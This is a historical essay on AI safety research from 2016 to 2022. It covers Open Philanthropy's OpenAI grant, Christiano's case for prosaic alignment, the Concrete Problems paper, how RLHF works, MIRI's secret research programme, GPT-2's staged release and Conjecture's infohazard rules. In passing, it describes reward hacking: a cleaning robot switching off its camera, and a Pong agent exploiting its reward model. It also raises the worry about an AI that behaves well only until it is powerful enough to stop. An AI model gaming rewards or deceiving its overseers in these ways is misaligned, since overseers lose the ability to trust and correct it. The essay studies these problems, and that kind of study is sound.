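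The announcement also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which companies were in the lead. Amodei had also contributed to the 10% estimate, so the forecast and the choice of grantee came partly from the same person. The two judgements therefore support each other less than independent ones would, though this doesn't make either of them wrong.

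Critics objected within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, pointed out that $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI's backers had pledged. He argued that if OpenAI didn't need the cash, it must have been selling the seat for the endorsement of the main funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and a commenter relayed the complaint that MIRI had received only a sixtieth as much. Another commenter replied that pledges aren't cash, so $30 million might have mattered a good deal to OpenAI. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because the grant would then have helped expand a company that he believed was making AI more dangerous.

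That dilemma has shaped debate about the OpenAI grant ever since. In a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world overall, and he said the grant had been largely about taking part in its early decisions. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later wrote that OpenAI would certainly have existed without the money. He thought it would probably have run short of funds sooner, and so created its for-profit company and raised outside investment before 2019. If so, the grant may have slowed OpenAI down slightly. But Moskovitz is not a neutral judge, and extra money also lets a laboratory try more experiments before it has to impress investors.

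The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. In a discussion that Remmelt (2023) opened with *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had ever made, because the board seat made it easier to push OpenAI toward alignment. He also guessed that people with EA motives who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though he didn't think the grant was the reason most of them were there. Nick Laing, who had raised the worry about speeding up AI, replied that if the guess was anywhere near right, the grant looked even worse to him.

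It is hard to say what the board seat achieved. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but he wasn't sure how much anyone could legally disclose. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, though for most of that time it was quite uncertain whether he would. Some critics take his return as proof that the seat was worth little, but many of them might have considered the grant good value if he had stayed away.

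## Safety research turns to existing machine learning systems, 2016–2022

Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who had advised Karnofsky on his 10% estimate, also helped change what safety researchers studied. Between 2016 and 2022, much of the field moved from theories about idealised agents to experiments on existing neural networks. This was partly because researchers inferred that an AGI built soon would probably resemble current systems, so safety methods that worked on those systems might also work on AGI.

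The turn to existing systems didn't require short timelines, though. Someone who thinks AGI will come from neural networks has some reason to study them even if they think AGI is fifty years away.

### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Paul Christiano set out the case for studying current methods. He called AGI "prosaic" if people could build it without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They might, for example, apply far more computing power to a known technique such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10% and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

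He worried that such a system would be very good at maximising a reward that is easy to calculate, while nobody knew how to write down a reward that captured what people want. He imagined a powerful reinforcement learner running an automated company for profit. The company might make cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate people and influence governments if that was more profitable. Companies could agree to tightly control such systems, but any company that broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

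Christiano assumed that waiting wouldn't make alignment much easier. The alignment proposals of 2016 depended little on the details that researchers would learn while building AGI. Even if each possible design needed its own solution, he argued, knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design. If that probability is 25%, researchers who start early and bet on the most likely design are slowed by at most a factor of four. He also assumed that an AGI built on some new idea would still use many existing techniques and so share some of their problems.

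Christiano used timelines to argue that alignment work on prosaic AGI was important. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He guessed that an hour of alignment work would be perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. For someone who gives AI a 20% chance of arriving that soon, the early case contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected value and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early case accounts for about 70% of the value of their work. On Christiano's numbers, a researcher who expected AGI to come late could still have good reason to work on current methods.

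### Five problems and a cleaning robot

By then, Christiano had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which listed experiments that machine learning researchers could start on. The paper described five ways a system could cause an accident and illustrated each with an office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
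| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera because it earns reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because nobody has time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in offices on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else in the office that the robot might damage, so the penalty has to cover change in general. The simplest version subtracts points according to how much the room differs from its original state, but this gives the robot a reason to resist every change, including changes people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That excludes changes that would have happened anyway, but standing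 still isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying something heavy. Both versions also depend on how the robot represents the room, since a spinning fan can count as changing constantly or not at all.

The designer could instead penalise the robot for being able to affect things, so that it doesn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives its owner very little influence, because it offers only two outcomes. The penalty could also lead the robot to smash the vase now so that it can't break it later.

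Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment for studying the problem, though they didn't solve it. An agent would have to move a block across a room full of vases without being told to avoid them, and the arrangement would change each time. If a general penalty taught the agent to leave the vases alone, researchers could test whether what it had learned carried over to other settings.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) justified this research by pointing to trends in AI rather than to a date for AGI. Reinforcement learning was improving, agents were working in more complex environments, and people were giving them more direct control over the world. The paper avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligence on the grounds that they led to imprecise speculation. Three of its authors had told Holden Karnofsky that transformative AI might well come within 20 years. That belief may have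 motivated them, but the case they made could also persuade readers who didn't share it.

### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI (2016) made a similar move in May, announcing that half its research team would spend at least a year studying what would happen if techniques like those then in use produced AGI. Jessica Taylor led this work, and the other half of the team continued with agent foundations.

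*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight problems. Several overlapped with those of Amodei and colleagues, but MIRI wanted solutions that would still work on systems far more capable than any that existed. It was interested in guarantees as strong as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes".

One problem was how to make a system detect that its training examples are ambiguous. In a well-known parable, an army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but the photographs show Soviet tanks only in sunshine and American tanks only under cloud, so the network learns to recognise the weather instead. A safer system would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask for clarification.

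Taylor explained one way to do this in a 2016 MIRI talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The system keeps a set of models that fit the examples so far. When a new photograph arrives, each model gives a probability that the tank is Soviet. If the probabilities differ by more than a chosen margin, the system asks a person and uses the answer to help discard bad models. With high probability, such a system can avoid serious errors without asking too many questions, but only if the set of models is simple and one of them is exactly right. No set of models that fits inside a computer will contain an exact copy of the world, so Taylor was studying a weaker assumption, that the system's starting beliefs give every possibility at least some fixed fraction of the probability it should have. Early results were promising in a few settings.

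MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which introduced the agenda, said the agenda would help most if advanced AI was relatively near and descended fairly directly from current machine learning. MIRI's agent foundations work assumed neither. In her talk, Taylor assumed that AGI would probably arrive in the next couple of decades and rely on something like deep learning. She wasn't confident of either assumption, but thought the scenario deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. She added, much as Christiano had, that someone who expected long timelines might still focus on short ones because they were more urgent.

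### How RLHF works

The best-known result of this shift came from work on scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict a person's judgements, so that a system could learn from a few real judgements and many predicted ones. A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made this work with modern neural networks, training simulated robots and players of Atari games. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One member of the team, Shane Legg, had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that he doubted anyone could make AI Friendly without a concrete design to work on.

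The method begins by having a person watch two clips of the agent's attempts, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one. People find it easier to compare two clips consistently than to give each a score.

Next, a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It assigns a number to each moment of a clip and adds the numbers up. If the totals for the two clips are *a* and *b*, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

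exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

The probability is 50% if the totals are equal, about 73% if the first is one point higher, and about 88% if it is two points higher. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the model never assigns any choice a probability above 95%.

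Finally, reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The agent never receives the true score of the game or task. As its behaviour changes, people compare new clips, which improves the reward model, and the process repeats.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on about 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal in most of them, but in Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while an agent could learn little from the score until it had already succeeded.

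The method also worked for goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Feedback was also cheap. An Atari run cost $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage, plus about $25 in computing.

People had to keep giving feedback during training. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training on Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. The reward model was fairly accurate for the agent's early behaviour, but not for its later behaviour. This is a small example of the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described.

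### From backflips to language models

Other researchers at OpenAI soon applied RLHF to language, first to tasks such as summarising text. In March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, into a general assistant (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of other story ideas, while the new model, InstructGPT, wrote about the frog.

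OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project. They first wrote good answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the first dataset, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers like these. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 further prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons and is much faster than judging one pair at a time. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward.

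In this last step, the researchers penalised the model for drifting too far from the version trained to imitate people, since a model trained too hard for a high score will exploit flaws in the reward model. They also kept training it on some of GPT-3's original training text, because RLHF alone had made it worse at several standard language tests. This extra training removed most of the loss. The researchers called such a loss an "alignment tax", and worried that companies would avoid any safety method that made their products less capable.

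The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They chose the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

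The contractors who judged InstructGPT's outputs had also supplied its training data, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate. A more serious limit is that the model learned to satisfy a particular group of people, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. It was no less biased than GPT-3 and followed most harmful instructions. When asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues had made the model much better at doing what its user wanted, but that is only part of making it safe. Researchers still dispute whether RLHF did more good than harm.

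### The objection from the foundations researchers

MIRI's senior researchers doubted that methods like these could align a superhuman AI. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, argued in 2016 that people could align only a small fraction of possible AI designs, and that developers would probably not find one of these designs unless they understood how their systems reasoned. In 2017 he compared early mistakes in AI design to a small choice that the creators of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the beginning, which was still causing security holes decades later.

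Yudkowsky made the related complaint that Christiano reasoned as though training a system to do something produced a system that does exactly that. In Yudkowsky's view, training produces a system that mostly does it, with strange deviations. People can find and correct these deviations in a weak system, but a single one might be fatal in a system more intelligent than its developers, and experiments on weak systems wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

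Christiano replied that showing a problem has no solution is very hard, because it requires ruling out every possible approach, and that MIRI's arguments came nowhere near doing so. He also thought that trying to align prosaic AGI would be useful even if MIRI was right. Clear evidence that nobody could align it would mean developers couldn't catch up on safety after building it, so the world would have to rely on coordination. That evidence might also persuade AI researchers to take coordination seriously.

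Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's technical grants, mostly agreed with Christiano in 2017. He gave only a 10% chance that MIRI's research on reliable agents, even if it reached maturity, would greatly help people to build aligned AI. He preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of. Borrowing an argument from Christiano, he said such systems needn't understand human values perfectly, because even a rough understanding would tell them that people don't want an AI to kill or manipulate them and would like it to ask when it is unsure. A system that starts out roughly right should therefore let people correct its remaining errors. Dewey also expected that if theory was lacking, weaker systems would fail visibly first, which would warn researchers in time. He accepted that there would be no such warning from an AI that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to stop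 doing so.

One reader of Dewey's argument suspected that Christiano's approach looked better mainly because far fewer people had tried to find fault with it. The experiments of the next five years couldn't settle this, because RLHF relies on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. Taylor had given the example of an AI rewarded for writing good stories. It might plagiarise, and copying a story is easier than finding out where it came from. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their approach didn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. But it let them find out quickly what worked and made them keep up with progress in machine learning. As a first step towards those harder problems, they pointed to earlier work that used RLHF to summarise whole books, a task where people can't easily check the result.

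### Were shorter timelines the cause?

Christiano is the clearest case of timelines influencing someone's choice to work on existing machine learning. At the time, he gave the possibility of AGI within 10 to 20 years as a reason, and within months he was working on RLHF at OpenAI. But it was one of several reasons, and his argument would have been fairly good without it. Dewey also considered timelines. He thought MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because that AI would look more like existing machine learning.

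Progress in deep learning made AGI seem nearer and gave safety researchers systems to experiment on. Other scientists had been training simple agents from human comparisons since about 2011. Christiano and colleagues could attempt much harder tasks in 2017 because they had learning algorithms from 2015 and 2016, along with OpenAI's new standard test environments. Someone who expected AGI in 2100 could have run the same experiments, and might well have wanted to.

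Jobs at AI companies also encouraged safety researchers to work on existing systems. Of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, three worked at Google and one at OpenAI, and both Amodei and Christiano had moved to OpenAI by the following summer. Companies had the computers and engineers this research needed, and later they had customers whose requests could serve as training data. They also had a commercial motive. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was better value than training a larger model, which gave OpenAI a reason to invest in alignment whatever it believed about AGI.

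The new research was also easier to defend to other scientists. MIRI expected its machine learning agenda to attract collaborators more easily than its work on logic. That mattered to Open Philanthropy, which was trying to build a field, because agent foundations had won few supporters among AI researchers.

A change in timelines is a poor explanation for MIRI's new agenda. When MIRI announced it, the organisation cited recent progress in deep learning and said its research as a whole remained agnostic about when AGI would come. Soares attributed the agenda largely to new staff with their own ideas and denied that MIRI's strategy had changed. MIRI's senior staff came to think short timelines more likely only after the agenda had begun, according to *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). If shorter timelines had been driving the work, MIRI should then have expanded it, but it cut the work back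 that same year. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explained that the problems had turned out to be less obviously tractable than those on its other agendas.

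## Research groups decide to publish less, 2017–2022

MIRI cut back its machine learning agenda in 2017 as it was starting another research programme, which it kept mostly secret. Over the next five years, OpenAI and Conjecture, a London start-up, also made rules for withholding some of their work. All three worried that spreading certain results could do harm, but not all of them cited short AGI timelines as the reason. MIRI argued that one of its main reasons for secrecy would be weaker if AGI was near.

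### MIRI moves its dates forward

In April 2017 MIRI announced that its senior staff had reassessed their AGI timelines and now thought short ones more likely. On average, research staff gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They disagreed about timelines, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by then.

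Some of MIRI's evidence was about people and money. AI research was attracting more funding and would probably attract more talent. DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading groups openly said they were trying to build AGI, and such groups were starting to look profitable. The main technical evidence was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had gone in a few months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the strongest. This worried MIRI because it didn't think AlphaGo contained a large new idea. If existing methods met so few obstacles when given enough computing power, people might need fewer conceptual breakthroughs to match human ability elsewhere.

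MIRI concluded that if AGI came early, few important new organisations would have time to appear, so its relationships with OpenAI, DeepMind and the main funders mattered more. It also concluded that its research had to produce useful results sooner and that AGI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning. MIRI said it had already been shifting its priorities in these ways and was now doing so faster and more confidently. Nate Soares, for example, handed over much of his management and communications work to spend more time on research.

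MIRI's pessimism about machine learning did more than its timelines to determine what it worked on next. Its new programme looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure by which nearly all modern neural networks learn. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a network a little at a time to reduce its errors, which can produce a system that works without anyone knowing how. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose products people could understand from the start. Although a greater chance of AGI coming from machine learning seems a reason to study machine learning, MIRI thought that an AGI built on current principles would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved the reliability of existing systems.

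### The closed programme

At first MIRI planned to keep the new work private only until late 2017 and then reconsider. In November 2018, it made most of its results "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018), meaning they would stay inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because publication would make AI safer.

The public learned only the outline of the programme. MIRI was building software to test its ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic. It called the aim "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject such as optimization without accidentally talking nonsense. The work needed a different kind of employee, and MIRI (2017) had announced in December of that year that it wanted to hire about ten researchers over two years, mostly software engineers. It expected its annual budget to rise from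 $1.9 million to $3.5 million by 2019.

MIRI kept its work secret partly to move faster, since explaining half-formed ideas takes time and it didn't think outsiders would get much from them. Soares compared the work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of observations about electricity and magnetism. Other scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce those observations to a few equations.

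Another reason was that researchers thought more freely in private. Many at MIRI knew that an idea about alignment might also help someone build a more powerful AI, and they found themselves avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for this danger. At MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions secret, people reported that those discussions went further. The evidence is weak because it comes from the researchers' own impressions, but this reason for secrecy would apply whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

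MIRI's fear of helping others build AGI was harder to assess. Soares explained it by comparing a theory of alignment to interval arithmetic and to probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes a computer's results more trustworthy but no faster. If a theory of alignment was like that, MIRI ought to publish it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A theory of alignment might likewise help people build more capable systems, perhaps five or ten years later, and MIRI didn't think it could tell in advance which of the two its theory would resemble.

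MIRI acknowledged that this fear matters less if AGI is near. If deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, a new theory wouldn't have time to influence how anyone built it. By this argument, a researcher who was sure AGI was close could safely have published. MIRI kept its results private partly because its staff were unsure and disagreed about timelines, and Soares didn't want to commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Short timelines therefore explain MIRI's hurry better than they explain its secrecy. They still gave MIRI an indirect reason for secrecy, because it expected secrecy to speed up its research, and speed matters more when there is less time.

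MIRI's history of the decision also suggests that timelines were not the main cause. Benya Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the programme around 2015, before the staff revised their timelines. MIRI said it hadn't adopted such a policy years earlier because it had needed to publish to raise money and to persuade AI researchers that the problem was real. By 2018 other groups were doing much of the persuading, and money was easier to find. Donors had given an unusually large amount in 2017, 42% of it in cryptocurrency, and many gave in December, when cryptocurrency prices peaked.

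Soares still expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to assess recruits, get advice from outside scientists and show donors that its work was worth supporting, and other safety researchers would miss whatever they might have learned from that work. He nevertheless thought the programme would move considerably faster overall.

Readers were divided when the MIRI employee Rob Bensinger (2018) posted *On MIRI's new research directions* for discussion. Ben Pace thought the rule sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress, but very bad for building a field. Donald Hobson worried about students, because he thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would solve alignment weren't yet researchers and would learn by reading work like MIRI's. His objection is strongest if timelines are long, but that is also when secrecy is most useful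 for stopping ideas from slowly leaking into AI development. A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout feared that he would spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that an alternative to neural networks would be much easier to understand. He argued that any program that can recognise cats has to be complicated, whatever its components, but suggested that building it from small reusable units that a person could follow might help. MIRI may have had a good answer, but it had decided not to publish the technical details.

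### Taylor's accusation

Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's earlier machine learning agenda, went further in a 2019 essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". She described an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. It said it couldn't reveal many of its reasons because they would help people build AGI even sooner. A colleague of hers had called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

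She argued that people raise more money when they promise a near breakthrough, and spend more when they fear that a rival is close to one. Her example of the first was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. It received €1.3 billion from the European Union, and many people already considered it a failure by 2013. Her example of the second was Japan's attempt in the 1980s to build intelligent computers, which fell far short of its goals but frightened the United States into starting its own programmes. She saw the same pattern in people who said they had to build AGI first because others would build it unsafely. She thought these people also had a reason to discuss strategy in private, where nobody could challenge their dates. Someone well regarded in the field had discouraged her from publishing technical arguments about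 timelines, saying that thinking about them might speed up AGI.

Taylor thought most of these people were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying, and that incentives pushed their estimates toward short timelines. The most common objection was that incentives also push toward long ones. Many senior AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, publicly said that AGI was far off, and they had reason to, since earlier periods of hype had ended in lost funding and credibility. One commenter noted that many of the short-timelines advocates he knew worked at nonprofits, so examples from business didn't show much about them. Another thought that a researcher could get most of the benefits of hype by predicting that narrow AI would transform industry while AGI remained distant.

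Commenters also disagreed about whether people could reasonably keep their evidence private. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that they sometimes could. For example, someone who expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together can't explain that forecast without giving everyone the idea of combining them. As a compromise, another commenter proposed that forecasters publish a full probability distribution and say roughly how much of it came from undisclosed technical reasons and how much from general evidence, such as past rates of progress. Readers who distrusted the source could then at least discount the private part.

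The essay raised the suspicion more successfully than it showed how wrong the dates were. In the comments, a reader cited a technical document that gave a 99% chance that the number of lifetimes needed to train human-level AI would be over 10,000 times the number of Go games needed to train AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The reader put that chance nearer 50% and complained that the figure was mostly guesswork. Six years later, another participant who had worried about exaggeration in 2019 wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that its promoters had been right about the direction whatever their incentives. Her reassessment supports the forecasts of short timelines, but it doesn't make an undisclosed argument any easier to check in advance.

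MIRI had published several of its reasons for changing its AI timelines in 2017, so the accusation only partly applies to its forecasts. It applies more to the research programme, because donors and recruits had to take MIRI's word that the work was promising.

### A failure that outsiders couldn't examine

MIRI's early reports were encouraging. MIRI wrote in its 2018 post that none of its staff expected the research to die out soon, and its review of that year described progress on the new directions as "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. A year later, MIRI was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

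Timelines clearly contributed to the decision to stop. Soares said that he and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard they thought alignment was. He argued that researchers whose work is too slow to meet its deadline should give it up and look for something that has a real chance. He didn't publish a new date for AGI, so it is impossible to tell how much each belief contributed. A researcher who had always expected AGI in 2040 might also have stopped after three years of disappointing results.

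Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme, and others moved to different experiments. Agent foundations work continued alongside the programme, and in 2020 MIRI published new mathematics for describing an agent that is part of its environment and for reasoning when none of one's hypotheses is true. MIRI's leaders had no replacement for the failed programme, and by 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priority.

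Soares didn't know whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. If the theory was wrong, other researchers should avoid it, but if the team made mistakes, someone else might succeed. MIRI had published so little that outsiders couldn't judge which explanation was most likely. The duplicated effort that TurnTrout feared can happen with failures too, since a researcher who doesn't know that an approach failed may spend years repeating it.

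Secrecy also removed a way of checking whether MIRI was making good progress. For several years MIRI had published numerical predictions of its public results and scored itself against them. In 2018 its results beat the prediction in none of the five categories and fell short in three, but MIRI warned that the scores didn't reflect its overall progress, because more of the work than expected had been private. It stopped making these predictions because it couldn't say what it would disclose in 2019. Outside criticism might have revealed the programme's problems before 2020, or it might have wasted the team's time, as Soares had feared.

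Some of the expected harms of secrecy had not appeared by 2020. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million that year, about twice as much as in 2018, and Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million. A few large donors were willing to trust an organisation they knew without seeing most of its work. Recruitment was less successful. MIRI added three researchers in 2018 and lowered its forecast for the end of 2019 from ten to between six and eight, but it had announced the secrecy rule only in November 2018, so the rule can't explain much of the shortfall.

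No one can say how much danger MIRI's secrecy prevented. Its research programme produced few concrete results, so it probably had little that would have helped anyone build AGI, but MIRI could not have known this in 2018. By 2022 its staff were trying to share more of their thinking, because they had become less confident about which approach was best. They were also more worried about AGI than in 2018, which is further evidence that urgency doesn't by itself lead to secrecy.

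### OpenAI's Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI reached a different position on what to withhold. In April 2018 it published a Charter, a statement of its principles, which Clark (2018), who worked on policy at the company, submitted to the US Congress with his testimony that month. OpenAI wrote that it was then publishing most of its AI research, but that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. MIRI was keeping its alignment research private because alignment insights might increase AI's abilities, while OpenAI hoped to separate safety research from research that increased those abilities, and to publish the safety research.

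In its Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said only that the timeline to AGI was uncertain. The limits on publishing that OpenAI expected would make sense on almost any timeline, because AI systems can be useful to criminals long before they reach AGI.

Another of its commitments did depend on a date. OpenAI feared that companies close to AGI might race one another and leave no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. The condition applied to a single project, so OpenAI could have believed that AGI was likely within two years and still kept competing, provided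 no rival's chance passed 50%. For example, three equally matched companies might each have a 30% chance.

The promise left a lot to OpenAI's judgement. It didn't say who would estimate the probability or decide whether a rival was safe enough, and OpenAI would negotiate the details case by case. A company is also likely to think itself more careful than its competitors. In April 2026 Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles no longer included the promise. Sam Altman had written earlier that month that the way to avoid a dangerous contest over AGI was to share the technology broadly so that nobody controlled it, whereas the promise had been to help one careful project finish first. OpenAI dropped the promise when many people thought AGI was much closer than in 2018, which made the promise more likely to matter.

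The first well-known test of the Charter's publishing policy came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI normally released its models, but this time it published a research paper and only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after looking for misuse and finding no strong evidence of it.

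OpenAI linked its decision to withhold GPT-2 to the Charter, but its argument did not depend on when AGI would arrive. It was worried about how people could misuse the model at the time. It also wanted AI laboratories to gain experience of withholding models and reach some agreement about how to do it, in case they one day had to withhold something really dangerous. Many AI researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected a publicity stunt. Others complained that academics couldn't study the model without access to it.

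The delay was short. In August 2019 two recent graduates released their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had published enough about its method for competent outsiders to copy it, so withholding the model gave people a few months to prepare. It would have done little to postpone AGI, because OpenAI had announced on the first day that a larger network trained on more text worked better, and that was the most useful information for a competitor.

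### Conjecture's rules for hazardous information

Connor Leahy had also tried to copy GPT-2 as a student in 2019. He announced that he would release his version, then decided not to, partly to support the idea that researchers should be able to agree to hold things back. In 2022 he helped found Conjecture, an alignment company that trained and experimented on large models. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out how it would keep dangerous information private. An infohazard is information that can do harm by spreading, which for Conjecture meant anything that would bring AGI closer.

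Conjecture planned to classify every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while selected groups could know about a private one. Any employee could ask for a new project to start as secret, and the company would normally agree. The company could make a project's results public only if everyone on the project consented and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. It also planned to dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including executives.

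The company didn't trust its whole staff with every secret because the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know. If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, they all keep it with probability *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, this is about 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable.

Conjecture's idea of a dangerous leak was also much more concrete than MIRI's. It included code or techniques for training neural networks faster, and even the company's interest in a technique that others had already published, since revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique.

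Of the three organisations, Conjecture connected secrecy to short timelines most directly. It wrote that AGI was not many years off and that existing companies were racing towards it, and it did not want to make the race worse. It added that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, so short timelines made the policy more practical. MIRI, by contrast, had argued in 2018 that its fear that its work would advance AI mattered less if AGI was near.

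Both arguments can be right, because the two organisations were withholding different kinds of research. A new theory of optimization might take a decade to influence the design of AI systems, so publishing it can do little harm if AGI arrives in five years. A technique that halves the cost of training a network is useful to a competitor immediately, and if AGI is only five years away, bringing it even one year closer is serious. As safety researchers worked more on large models, more of their findings were immediately useful in this way, and a belief in short timelines became a better reason to keep those findings secret.

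## The scaling hypothesis and the founding of Anthropic

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), published by OpenAI researchers in January 2020, showed that language models improve predictably as developers train larger models with more data and computation. Any competitor could use this finding immediately. About a year later, four of the paper's ten authors helped found Anthropic, which set out to build the same kind of model more safely. They expected scaling to keep working, which made very capable AI seem near, and they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to handle it.

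### The "big blob of compute"

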